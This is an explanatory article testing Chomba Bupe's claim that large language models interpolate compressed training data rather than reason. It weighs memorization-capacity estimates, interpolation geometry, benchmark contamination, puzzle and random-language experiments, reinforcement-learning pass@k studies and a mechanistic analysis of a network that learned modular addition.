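# Chomba Bupe's claim that large language models interpolate their training data rather than reason

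## Bupe's claim and how it could be tested

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a program with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, trained to predict the next piece of a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on LLMs. Since LLMs began to write essays and working code, researchers have disagreed about how they do it. Chomba Bupe, who writes about machine learning on X and earlier did so on Quora, argues that what looks like reasoning is a kind of recall. In Bupe's account, LLMs store their training data by lossy compression, which saves space by discarding detail, so they can retrieve only an approximation of it. They then interpolate, meaning that they answer a new case by blending known cases near it. Bupe concludes that LLMs neither reason nor generalize. A search for Bupe's posts on X found none, so the claim appears here in paraphrase and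 without dates, and the only text by Bupe discussed below is an undated Quora answer.

That answer, which the website Data Science Central republished, is about image recognition and games rather than language. In *Unsolved Problems in Machine Learning*, Bupe says that no machine-learning problem Bupe knows of counts as solved, because researchers solve easier versions of hard problems. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, is "a toy problem" compared with the real variation in how people write digits. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs on which programs have outscored people, covers a small part of what human vision does. Object detectors draw flat boxes around objects positioned in three-dimensional space. Bupe also describes a personal project, a machine meant to "see", which had to be narrowed to a niche before it was feasible. Bupe thinks it sensible to solve the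 easier problems first. The same point applies to language models, since a high score shows that a system can do the test but not how far its ability extends beyond it.

To train a large language model, developers collect a very large body of text and cut it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters slightly so that the token that did come next gets a higher probability, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. To produce text, the model computes these probabilities from the prompt, samples one token, adds it to the text and starts again, as Stanford University's lecture slides on language models explain.

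Afterwards developers train the model on examples of instructions and answers, and on human preferences between answers. Many models also go through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Such models usually write a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before the answer. Nobody installs a database of texts or the rules of arithmetic at any stage. If a model contains either, it does so because that lowered its prediction error or raised its score, and experiments are needed to find out which of them it contains.

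### Related accounts

The compression analogy became widely known through the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, whose 2023 essay in *The New Yorker* described ChatGPT as a blurry JPEG of the web. JPEG is an image format that saves space by dropping details the eye hardly notices, such as subtle variations of colour. The machine-learning researcher Delip Rao did not accept the comparison. Cho defended it in *Are JPEG and LM similar to each other?*, but in a form that supports Bupe's claim less than one might expect. Cho treats a compression algorithm as a way to produce a concise description that closely mimics an original probability distribution. On that definition, a network that had learned to add would also be compressed data, because the rule for addition is a very short description of all correct sums. Accepting that LLMs are compressors therefore leaves open whether they compute anything.

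François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles to test AI systems on unfamiliar tasks, has described LLMs in terms close to Bupe's. In a February 2024 remark quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (Willison, 2024), Chollet called them "a big curve fit to a very large dataset" that work "via memorization and interpolation". Chollet thought LLMs were useful for automating known tasks but expected them to fail at tasks that require adapting to something new. In December 2024, however, after OpenAI's o3 model did well on the ARC puzzles, Chollet credited it with an ability to adapt to new tasks that earlier GPT models had lacked.

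Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, makes a more hedged version of the claim in an interview posted under the title *Jeremy Howard is bearish on LLMs*. Howard frames it in terms of the training distribution, which is the range of texts and tasks that the training data represent and how often each occurs. Asked in effect whether LLMs can extrapolate beyond this distribution, Howard says they cannot, but adds that it is so big, and the ways of interpolating within it so many, that nobody knows yet where the limits are.

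*Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial, 2025) takes a middle view. It rejects the idea that LLMs merely emit the most likely next token. Given the prompt "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =", a model answers 12. The usual continuation of "8 + 3 =" is 11, so the model must have picked up from the two examples that the task is now a + b + 1. The paper also cites experiments in which models correctly continue a repeated sequence of random tokens, where there is nothing to remember from training. Later work found, however, that this ability weakens when the tokens are rare in the training data. The paper concludes that models extrapolate from what they learned in training, and that the prompt directs them to the relevant part of it.

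In their scheme, borrowed from educational theory, this lets a model explain and classify familiar material but not apply a generalization to a new set of items by itself. They extend the conclusion to models trained to write chains of thought, based on early ones such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1. That part of the argument has become outdated fastest. They say "extrapolate" where Bupe says "interpolate", but both may be describing largely the same observation.

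### Three versions of the claim

Bupe's claim runs together at least three statements, and different evidence would refute each.

The strictest reading of Bupe's claim is retrieval, in which the model answers by recalling stored text or a stored answer. A looser reading is blending, in which the model has no stored answer but mixes the answers to similar cases it has stored. The loosest is recombination, in which the model does apply methods, possibly in combinations nobody has tried, but every method was already in its training data and the model never produces a new kind of idea.

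Recombination is by far the easiest of these to defend, but it leaves out most of what makes the claim striking. A student who solves an exam problem by combining two techniques from the course is reasoning by any ordinary standard. If Bupe's argument establishes only that LLMs recombine their training data, it may follow that they have no new ideas, but not that they do not reason.

Addition shows how the mechanisms differ. Suppose a system has seen the sums of all 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers except 47 + 38. A lookup table, which is pure retrieval, has no entry for that sum. At best it returns the answer to the closest entry, perhaps 47 + 37, and is off by one. A system that blends neighbours averages the answers to 46 + 38 and 48 + 38, which are 84 and 86, and correctly gets 85. A learned procedure is a sequence of internal steps that computes the answer and works for cases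 never seen. It also gets 85, by adding seven and eight to make fifteen, writing five, carrying one, and so on.

The withheld sum therefore rules out the table but does not distinguish the blend from the procedure. A ten-digit sum does, because every answer available to the blending system lies between 20 and 198, and any weighted average of those answers also lies in that range.

| Mechanism | 47 + 38, withheld | 4,718,203,956 + 3,390,415,287 |
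|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | no entry; the nearest gives 84 or 86 | no entry |
| Blend of neighbours | 85 | at most 198 |
| Learned procedure | 85 | 8,108,619,243 |

A real model has also seen long sums in training, but only a small fraction of the possible ones. There are about 8 × 10¹⁹ ordered pairs of ten-digit numbers. Even if each token in a training set of 15 trillion tokens represented a different pair, the set would cover fewer than one in five million of them.

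Failure on the long sum is harder to interpret than success, because a network may have learned to carry correctly only up to a certain length, or it may lose its place among the digits. A single wrong digit caused by a missed carry suggests that the network made a mistake in applying a procedure, while an answer of the wrong size suggests that it had no procedure. Success is not evidence against the recombination version of the claim, since school textbooks teach column addition. Evidence against that version has to come from problems whose solution nobody knew, such as the open mathematical questions that AI systems have recently settled.

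The example also assumes that the experimenter controls the system's training data, which is rarely true of commercial models. Test questions or close equivalents turn up in their training data, a problem known as contamination. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) argues that recent gains on standard tests reflect both real improvement and the accumulation of these close equivalents as training sets grow. A defender of the retrieval version can therefore reasonably ask for stronger evidence than a good score on a public test.

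The lookup-table comparison is not always meant as a literal description of the mechanism. The essay *Against LLM reductionism* grants that LLMs are "in a sense" massive lookup tables, but suggests that people who say so are really making a prediction. If models learn only shallow patterns, they should do badly on out-of-distribution cases, which differ from the training data in some stated respect such as task, length or format. On this reading, how accuracy changes when the problem changes matters more than whether the model is literally a lookup table.

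### The compression analogy in numbers

A model's parameters can store only a limited amount of information, which puts a calculable limit on retrieval. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured this limit in *How much do language models memorize?* They trained small models on random strings of tokens. These strings have no pattern, so a model can predict one only by having stored it, and the experimenters know exactly how much information the strings contain. As the dataset grew, the amount stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the parameters' numerical precision from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so the models used almost none of the extra bits for storage.

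At 3.6 bits each, 8 billion parameters hold about 3.6 gigabytes. A model of that size may train on 15 trillion tokens. At four bytes per token, that is 60 terabytes, nearly 17,000 times the model's capacity. Morris and colleagues put the same amount of text at about 7 terabytes on disk, still close to 2,000 times the capacity. Measured in tokens rather than bytes, the model has room for one bit per 520 tokens, or roughly one bit per page.

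The estimate comes from much smaller models. Morris and colleagues tabulate capacity for models with between about 80,000 and 7 million parameters, so applying the figure to 8 billion means extrapolating more than a thousandfold. The estimate also depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar method, with random labels, and arrived at roughly 0.8 bits per parameter, which would give the same 8-billion-parameter model a capacity of 0.8 gigabytes. Its measured maxima are amounts that the models did store, and a better training run might store more. Even so, the model could not hold a complete copy of its training text. A parameter written in 16 bits cannot carry more than 16 bits, so 8 billion of them can hold at most 16 gigabytes, while the text takes up thousands.

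The arithmetic does not rule out that models store a great deal. As uncompressed text, 3.6 gigabytes is about six thousand long books. Training data repeat famous passages, standard pieces of code and textbook exercises many times, and people tend to ask about these same things. A model that stored a tiny fraction of the data could therefore draw a much larger fraction of its answers from memory. Models can also recite some texts word for word.

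Bupe's claim is about a lossy copy of the training data, which raises the question of what a model keeps when it has to discard more than 99.9 per cent. The answer depends on how prediction and compression are connected. The University of Washington's *Meet LLMc* (2025), a report on a program that compresses text with an LLM, relies on a standard theorem of information theory that the shortest code for a symbol has a length proportional to the negative logarithm of its probability. A token the model gave a probability of one half takes one bit to encode, and a token it gave a probability of one in 1,024 takes ten. Training a model to predict text therefore also trains it to compress text.

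When compressing a page of correct sums, a system that cannot add has to spread its probability over, say, a hundred plausible answers, and needs between six and seven bits for each sum. A system that can add needs almost none, and the rule takes up far less room than the answers would. JPEG-style blurring would do poorly on such a page, because a sum that is approximately right is wrong. So when storage is scarce, a system compresses better by finding the rule wherever the data follow one. Princeton University's *I am, myself, a lossy compression* makes the general point by contrast with a lookup table, which does not generalize because it keeps every quirk of the particular file.

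Whether training actually finds such rules is another question, and on this Morris and colleagues have some evidence. They separate what a model knows about its particular dataset, which they call unintended memorization, from what it knows about the process that generated the data, which they call generalization. To measure the former they take a reference model that approximates the general run of text and ask how many bits it needs to encode a passage. They then ask how many are needed when the trained model is available as well. In symbols, with X for the data, Θ for the reference and Θ̂ for the trained model,

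mem(X) = H(X | Θ) − H(X | Θ, Θ̂),

where H counts the bits still needed. If the reference needs 100 bits for a sentence and the trained model brings this down to 30, the model has memorized 70 bits of it. The subtraction is there for cases like a training example that gives the 31 digits of 2¹⁰⁰. A model that outputs them might be reciting or calculating, and only the former should count as memorization.

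When they trained models on real text, memorization in this sense rose until the models' capacity was full. With still larger datasets it fell, and the models relied more on patterns that hold across texts, as one would expect if limited capacity pushes a network to find regularities instead of storing cases. This is weaker evidence for reasoning than it sounds, because "generalization" here covers everything that the reference model also predicts well, including grammar and common turns of phrase. The reference model for text was a larger model trained on a superset of the same data, so a famous speech that both models had memorized would count as generalization. The result is evidence against retrieval as a full account of how LLMs work, but it does not show whether the regularities are procedures, like carrying in arithmetic, or something more like a smooth blend of examples.

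### What "interpolation" can mean

Interpolation has an exact definition in geometry, and Bupe's claim fails under it for reasons that have little to do with whether models reason. Each training example is a point whose coordinates are its measurements, such as the brightness of every pixel in a picture. The convex hull of these points is the set of all their weighted averages, with weights that are never negative and add up to one. For pins in a board, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. A model interpolates when a new case falls inside the hull and extrapolates when it falls outside. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that new cases almost never fall inside the hull when there are more than about a hundred coordinates.

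A point is inside the hull only if it does not extend beyond the training points in any direction. This is easy in two dimensions, but with thousands of coordinates there are so many directions that nearly every new example is the most extreme in one of them. Volume also concentrates near the surface as dimensions increase. In a disc, 98 per cent of the area lies within 99 per cent of the radius, but in a ball of 1,000 dimensions less than 0.01 per cent of the volume does, and almost all of it lies in a thin shell at the surface. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) concludes that generalizing in such spaces requires extrapolation even when the new cases come from the same source as the old.

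The theorem that Balestriero and colleagues cite concerns points spread evenly through a ball of d dimensions. As d grows, the chance that a new point lands inside the hull of the others tends to one if the number of points is above 2 to the power d/2, divided by d, and to zero if it is below. That threshold is about 11 trillion points for 100 dimensions and about 6 × 10²⁷ for 200. Their experiments with photographs show the same drop with far fewer dimensions. They took the 512 coordinates that a trained image network computes to represent each ImageNet picture, and tested random selections of them. With 10 coordinates, 90 per cent of the test pictures lay in the hull of the training pictures; with 20 it was 26 per cent, and with 30 only 1 per cent. Networks of this kind still classify such pictures well, so if classifying pictures outside the hull counts as extrapolation, their limits don't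 come from being confined to interpolation.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, disputes the finding for the last hidden layer, the final internal stage before a network gives its output. Most test samples there do lie inside the hull of the training samples. Whether the network got a test sample right was also more closely related to the sample's distance from the training set than to whether it lay inside the hull. Bonnasse-Gahot concludes that typical networks do seem to interpolate in this looser sense of being close to the training data.

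Bupe's claim depends on this sense of interpolation, in which accuracy should fall with distance from known cases. One difficulty is that "curve fitting" does not imply such a fall, since a curve of the right form stays accurate far from the data. For example, fitting the formula "answer = p × a + q × b" to two-digit sums gives p = 1 and q = 1, and the formula then gets every ten-digit sum right. The other difficulty is that texts have no natural coordinates, so the distance between two problems depends on how they are represented, and a network learns its own representation. If it has learned to group sums by which columns carry, then "blending nearby cases" in that space may just be a description of addition.

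Any success can be made to look like interpolation if one has enough freedom to choose the representation. An objection posted alongside *Jeremy Howard is bearish on LLMs* makes this point against Howard's version of the claim. If the training distribution includes everything anyone has written and every recombination of it at any level of abstraction, it is unclear what would lie outside it, and one can always explain a failure afterwards by saying that the problem must have been outside the distribution. Researchers can avoid this by stating in advance how a problem differs from the training data, such as in its length or the rules it uses, and then measuring the drop in accuracy.

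## Tests on altered and unfamiliar problems

In 2024, researchers at Apple rewrote school mathematics problems for a test called GSM-Symbolic, and models' scores dropped substantially when the new versions contained irrelevant phrases. Rewriting problems doesn't establish how much the new ones differ from the training data, which the developers of commercial models keep secret. Later studies have addressed this by training models on the researchers' own data, generating tasks at random, or searching the training data of an open model.

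### Letter puzzles with known training data

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained models from scratch on puzzles from a generator they call DataAlchemy. Each puzzle gives a short string of letters, followed by labels for two operations. "Rotate" moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so A becomes N and N becomes A. "Shift" moves the first letter to the end. The model has to write the string after the first operation and then after the second. Given APPL with rotate and then shift, it should write NCCY and then CCYN. In the actual puzzles, the labels are arbitrary codes instead of words like "rotate", and the training data doesn't explain them.

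When the test used the same pairs of operations as the training data, the models solved every puzzle. Accuracy fell to 0.01 per cent in one experiment where the training data covered three of the four possible pairs and the test used the fourth, shift followed by shift.

The errors are more informative than the score. One model, trained only on rotate-then-shift, received the string HUSP with an instruction to rotate twice. It correctly rotated once to get UHFC, but then shifted that to get HFCU. The right answer was HUSP, because two rotations move each letter 26 places, back to where it began. HFCU is the exact answer to the kind of puzzle the model was trained on, rather than an approximation of the right answer or a mixture of answers to similar strings. Models trained on rotate-then-shift and tested on shift-then-rotate also applied the operations in the trained order. These two operations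 give the same result in either order, so the models' final answers were all right even though their intermediate steps were all wrong.

So the models could carry out both operations but did not use the labels to choose between them. Little in their training required them to. If every puzzle is rotate-then-shift, a model that ignores the labels gets a perfect score. Even with three pairs in the training data, a rotation followed every initial shift, so the rule "after a shift, rotate" fit those examples as well as "do what the label says".

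When about one in every 6,700 training examples was a puzzle of the missing kind, models quickly generalized to the rest. Zhao and colleagues call this additional training a patch that slightly widens the range of familiar cases. They may be right, but so few examples cannot contain the answers to all the others, so retrieval does not explain the improvement.

Changing the length of the strings hurt performance as much. Models trained on four-letter strings got no string of two, three, five or six letters entirely right. Asked to rotate and shift IGLLQ, one model answered with four letters, TYYV, instead of the correct TYYDV. Performance improved when the researchers packed the training texts together in a way that varied their effective length.

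Zhao and colleagues also support their account with a theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R_test ≤ R_train + 2BΔ + B √(log(1/δ) / 2n).

R_test is the expected error on the test, and R_train is the average error on the n training examples. B is the largest possible error on one example. Δ measures how much the training and test distributions differ, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they do not overlap. The inequality holds, but it gives only an upper bound on the test error. Since no error exceeds B, the bound rules nothing out once Δ reaches one half, and Δ is 1 when the tested pair of operations is absent from the training data. Δ is also 1 for a system that has learned column addition from two-digit sums and is tested on ten-digit ones, yet that system makes no mistakes, so the theorem allows the failures but does not predict them.

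Small models trained on toy puzzles may not behave like large ones trained on most of the web. The models that Zhao and colleagues trained from scratch had between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters. They also fine-tuned two existing models by training them further on the puzzles. On an unseen combination of familiar operations, LLaMA3-8B got 8.5 per cent right and Qwen3-14B got 0.01 per cent. These results answer the concern about size, but not entirely the one about training, because each model processed some 3 million puzzles (24,000 steps of 128 examples) in a single rigid format, which could teach almost any system to ignore the labels. Nobody told the models in words what the operations were, either.

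The result covers only the models tested, none of which was a frontier model of 2026. If it also held for current LLMs, it would count against even the weakest version of Bupe's claim, recombination, because that version grants that models can combine methods they know.

### Randomly generated languages

Experimenters can also test a commercial model on tasks that nobody had a reason to write about. Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama (2025), in *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning*, generated tiny artificial languages. Each language uses the letters a, b and c and comes from a machine with three states. From each state, each letter moves the machine to a state, possibly the same one. A string belongs to the language if the machine ends in an accepting state after reading it. A program chooses the starting state, the nine moves and the accepting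 states at random, and discards machines that have unreachable states or that accept every string or none.

In one task, the model sees a sequence of 30 letters, each followed by a 1 if the letters so far form a string in the language and a 0 if they do not. The last digit is missing, and the model has to supply it. For the language of strings with an even number of a's, a shorter sequence might read a0b0c0a1b1c1a0a1b1b1c1c1a0a, and the missing digit is 1. In the other task, the model sees 30 strings from the language and has to complete a new one.

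The researchers compared LLMs with n-gram models, which are among the simplest language models. An n-gram model takes the last few symbols, finds where they occurred earlier and copies what came next. The sequence above ends in "0a", which occurs twice earlier, both times followed by 1, so a 3-gram model gets the right answer without counting anything. The table gives accuracy in per cent. For the LLMs without an explanation, it shows the better result from two prompts, one asking for an immediate answer and one for step-by-step reasoning.

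| System | Missing verdict | String completion |
|---|---|---|
| Search through all possible machines | 96.4 | 100.0 |
| 6-gram | 93.5 | 91.7 |
| 4-gram | 91.1 | 89.6 |
| Best LLM | 88.7 (Qwen2.5-7B) | 82.8 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| GPT-5 | 83.6 | 77.9 |
| GPT-5 with the best explanation | 96.7 | 87.5 |
| Trivial guessing | 68.9 | 53.3 |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that LLMs have learned models of particular languages but no general theory of language. However, the LLMs did worse than an n-gram model, which is awkward for Bupe's claim because an n-gram model works purely by retrieval, here from the prompt instead of the training data.

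GPT-5's scores with an explanation complicate the conclusion further. When the prompt described the structure, either as a three-state machine or as a house with three rooms and coloured walls, GPT-5 supplied the missing verdict as often as the exhaustive search did. Its failures without an explanation came from not inferring that a small machine lay behind the symbols. Explanations helped less with string completion, where the house version raised its score to 87.5 per cent and the three-state version lowered it to 66 per cent.

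The random draw does not guarantee that a language is new to a model. Gupta and colleagues point out that only 78,786 such machines exist and that some are well known. One accepts a string if its letters, read as 0, 1 and 2, add up to a multiple of three. The two LLMs tested on this machine did worse on it than on the average machine. Still, each machine has about 2 × 10¹⁴ possible 30-letter sequences, so no model can have stored the verdicts for all of them.

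The blending version of the claim is harder to rule out, because a 6-gram model gets 93.5 per cent by matching nearby cases. GPT-5 scores only slightly higher, and the comparison covers only 30 languages. GPT-5, released in August 2025, is also the newest model in the study, so there are no scores for models released in 2026.

### Reworded test questions in the training data

Sometimes an answer's precision shows that a model retrieved it. *Reasoning or Recall?* gave four LLMs tables of values from mathematical functions, without the formulas, and asked for estimates such as the integral or the lowest point. On standard test functions, some answers were correct to several decimal places, far more precise than such sparse data could support. These exact matches disappeared when the researchers used a function they had composed themselves. But predictions improved as the tables grew, so the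 models were also using the data.

Retrieval is harder to spot when the training data contain a reworded version of a test question. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* measured how often this happens with Olmo 3, whose developers publish its training data. The researchers searched all the data from its later training stages and a 1 per cent sample of the earlier text, about 260 gigabytes in total. They used a network to convert each passage and test question into a list of numbers that reflects its content, then had an LLM examine the closest matches. The LLM counted a pair as equivalent if learning to solve the training item would be enough to solve the test item.

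The search found equivalents in the training data for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76 per cent of the problems from the competition site CodeForces. For example, one MBPP problem is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained a function that does this under another name and by a different method. Developers usually filter test questions out of training data by looking for shared stretches of text, but the best such filter caught only 6.5 per cent of the CodeForces equivalents.

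To find out how much equivalents help, the researchers trained Olmo 3 on new ones they wrote for half of MuSR, a test with questions about short invented stories. Accuracy rose from 66 per cent to between 86 and 88 per cent. It rose as much on the other half, although the training included no equivalents of those questions. Training on texts that only resembled MuSR questions made little difference. On a separate set of detective stories, accuracy stayed at about 28 per cent. The researchers call this pattern shallow generalization. The detective stories are a weak check, however, because random guessing would score 24 per cent.

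They then tested a more realistic share of equivalent examples. They estimated from the MBPP search that about four in 10,000 training examples are equivalent to any given test question. They trained three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 10,000 examples, with four equivalents for each question in half of MuSR. These models scored 10 to 11 percentage points higher on the other half than models trained without the equivalents. For Olmo 3, part of that gap arose because the model trained without the equivalents got worse.

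Retrieval does not explain these gains, since they extend to questions without equivalents. They fit better with the blending version of the claim, or with a skill that works only on one kind of question. Training on reworded logic puzzles brought no clear gain, and one set cut accuracy from 37 to 28 per cent. But training on MBPP equivalents raised the score on a different programming test, HumanEval, from 55 to 67 per cent, which looks like wider learning.

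The researchers therefore describe gains on such tests as confounded, and explicitly not as illusory. They also define an equivalent broadly, to include a more general problem with the same solution. A student who had worked through a good textbook would also count as contaminated under this definition. The experiments cover small open models, and the amount of contamination in the largest commercial models is unknown.

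### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

Reinforcement learning could in principle give a model methods that its training data lacked, which the recombination version of Bupe's claim rules out. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the variant usually used for mathematics and code, a program checks each answer. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether RLVR produces abilities that the base model (the model before reinforcement learning) lacked.

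They used a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves the easier one in 30 per cent of attempts and the harder one in 2 per cent. Reinforcement learning raises the first rate to 90 per cent and lowers the second to zero. The average pass@k values over both problems are then as follows.

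| Attempts (k) | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 10 | 58% | 50% |
| 256 | nearly 100% | 50% |

The trained model does far better with one attempt, but the base model can solve more of the problems when given many. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains the published results as a polarization, in which training makes the model nearly certain to solve some problems and less likely to solve others.

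Yue and colleagues found such a crossover on every mathematics test they tried, in Qwen2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. They found similar patterns in programming and in questions about images. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this, because when the researchers read a base model's answers to the 25 hardest school problems it had solved, they found at least one correct chain of thought for 24 of them. Training on the outputs of a stronger model, by contrast, raised the whole curve. Yue and colleagues conclude that the reinforcement learning of the time made existing solutions more likely without adding new ones, and they leave open whether much more of it would change that.

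Later work has partly confirmed this. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school problems that a small model got right only after reinforcement learning. The base model solved 23.5 per cent of them on a single sampled attempt and all 29 within 64. Longer training did improve reasoning modestly, but better-formatted answers had a larger effect.

Other replies dispute that the crossover shows a limit. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that training can commit a model to a wrong approach before it finds a rare correct one. If one attempt in 100 is correct and each training step samples eight attempts, 92 per cent of steps will have no correct solution to reinforce. On this account, the model loses solutions it could previously reach, but it may still be able to gain new ones.

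*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that during training, a model became able to solve some problems it had previously failed in 256 attempts, but could no longer solve others. When the researchers trained only on problems the model had failed in all eight attempts, its pass@256 rose above the base model's.

The best-known reply from work on longer training is ProRL, by Liu and colleagues (2025). According to the summary of the dispute in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026), they contend that prolonged reinforcement learning across varied subjects extends the range of problems a model can solve. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) offers a theorem that would reconcile their position with that of Yue and colleagues. Under the theorem's assumptions, a crossover occurs if and only if training lowers success on hard problems that the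 base model rarely solves.

A base model gives every possible text some tiny probability, so with enough attempts it would produce any solution, as would a random generator. Pass@k is therefore only useful evidence that a solution was "already in the base model" when the number of attempts is realistic. Even then, the solution may not have been in the training data. A base model that writes a correct solution once in 100 attempts may have recalled it or worked it out, and pass@k is the same in either case. Even if Yue and colleagues are right about reinforcement learning, this would only show that the ability comes from the earlier training, and whether it is reasoning or interpolation would remain undecided.

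### What failure on a changed problem can show

People also do worse when a familiar task changes. Most adults can add 27 and 65 in ordinary numbers, but many would struggle in base nine, where a column carries at nine instead of ten and the answer is 103. We would not normally conclude that they cannot reason. A drop in accuracy is therefore weak evidence by itself, and it helps to look at the kind of mistake. Someone who answers 83 has worked in base nine but forgotten to carry, while someone who answers 92 has added in base ten as usual. The model that turned HUSP into HFCU made the second kind of mistake, applying a habit where it did not belong. People do this too, though usually not every time.

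It also matters whether the model still fails when it has the help a person would ask for, which is an explanation of the rule, a few examples and room to work. The DataAlchemy models had no explanation and recovered after a small number of examples. GPT-5 recovered on the missing-verdict task once the prompt described the rule. String completion is stronger evidence for a sceptic, because GPT-5 did worse than a 4-gram model even with the most helpful explanation, although the exhaustive search shows that the 30 example strings almost always contain enough information to find a valid completion.

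## Stored text and learned procedures inside the models

Besides testing models on changed problems, researchers can plant known texts in the training data or examine how the trained network processes a question.

### How often a text has to appear

For *Hubble* (2025), Wei, Godbole and colleagues trained pairs of language models on the same filtered collection of English web pages. The only difference within each pair was that one model's data also included book passages, biographies and test questions. The researchers inserted each text 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, choosing the number at random. The models had 1 or 8 billion parameters and trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens, and the insertions made up at most 0.08 per cent of the data.

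The table shows how well the largest model remembered passages from little-read books. It gives the chance that the model predicts a randomly chosen inserted passage better than one that was never in the training data, so 50 per cent means no detectable memory.

| Copies in 500 billion tokens | Inserted passage predicted better |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54% |
| 4 | 56% |
| 16 | 73% |
| 64 | 99.6% |
| 256 | 100% |

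On nearly every measure, the model trained on 500 billion tokens memorized texts less well than the one trained on 100 billion when both saw the same number of copies. Memorization therefore depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the corpus, and also on when it appears. When the researchers inserted texts only during the first quarter of training, the model had forgotten them by the end. Bupe's description of stored copies fits texts that recur constantly much better than a page that appeared once.

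The inserted test questions produced a clear case of retrieval going wrong on WinoGrande, a test of common sense whose questions come in near-identical pairs with opposite answers. In a typical pair of this kind, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase, and one question asks which of them is too large while the other asks which is too small. Models that had one question of a pair in their training data did worse on its twin than on questions that were new to them. A system that copied the answer from the most similar stored question would make the same mistake.

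### Exact output without an exact copy

A language model can complete a passage word for word even if that passage was deleted from its data before training. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters and collected about 152,000 passages of 50 tokens whose second half the model wrote exactly when given the first. They then deleted those passages from the data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40 per cent of them exactly.

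The deletion had removed only identical copies. One surviving passage was the sentence from the American Declaration of Independence with "(and women)" added after "all men", which is easy to reconstruct from the usual wording. The researchers searched the data for a random sample of the surviving passages and found near-duplicates of every one. When they instead deleted any stretch of text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a target, the new model completed only about 1 per cent of the targets. Most of these followed simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. Liu and colleagues found no case of what they call "creative generalization".

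They also produced the effect deliberately. They took a recent text of about 250 tokens, made up to 2,000 copies, each with about half its tokens replaced by random ones, and trained existing models on the copies. Even a model with half a billion parameters then wrote out the original text word for word. Each copy had lost different tokens, so the copies together contained the whole text, though no single copy did.

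Exact output can therefore come from a stored passage, a blend of near-copies or a rule that generates the text. Blending near-copies is close to what Bupe describes, since the model recovers the text by combining imperfect versions of it, but the result isn't blurred. A model that continues a list of Roman numerals it has never seen is applying a rule, though a very simple one. The finding also counts against the common argument that a model must have worked out a sentence if it isn't in the training data. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) likewise describes memorization as more than verbatim recall, since models can patch together partly overlapping passages.

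### A small network that learned to add

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, observed a network move from memorizing answers to computing them. Its task was addition modulo 113, in which counting starts again at 0 after 112, so 100 + 50 is 37. The network trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 ordered pairs of numbers and had to answer the rest. It received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to indicate that 46 comes just before 47.

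The researchers worked out the finished network's method from its parameters. It first places each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w is 2πk/113 for some whole number k, and represents that position by the cosine and sine of the angle. It then combines the two numbers with the identities taught in school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

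This adds the angles. Finally, the network scores each possible answer c as cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct sum. A full turn of the circle leaves the cosine unchanged, so sums past 112 need no special treatment.

With only one value of k, some wrong answers would score almost as well as the right one. For k = 14, an answer that is off by eight scores 0.998. The network avoids this by adding the scores for five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the answer that is off by eight scores about 1.4. Removing these five frequencies from the network's output reduced it to guessing, while removing all the others improved its predictions.

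By about 1,400 passes through the training data, the network had memorized the training sums but did badly on the rest. Over the next 8,000 passes, it developed the trigonometric mechanism while its test results hardly changed. It then shed the memorized answers, and its accuracy on unseen sums rose to nearly 100 per cent. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large parameters, drove this change because the trigonometric solution works with smaller ones. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, the network never learned to generalize.

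As with 47 + 38 in the earlier example, correct answers alone would not rule out blending, but this network's parameters show that it calculated its answers. However, the network was tiny, did only this task, and had no symbol for any number above 112.

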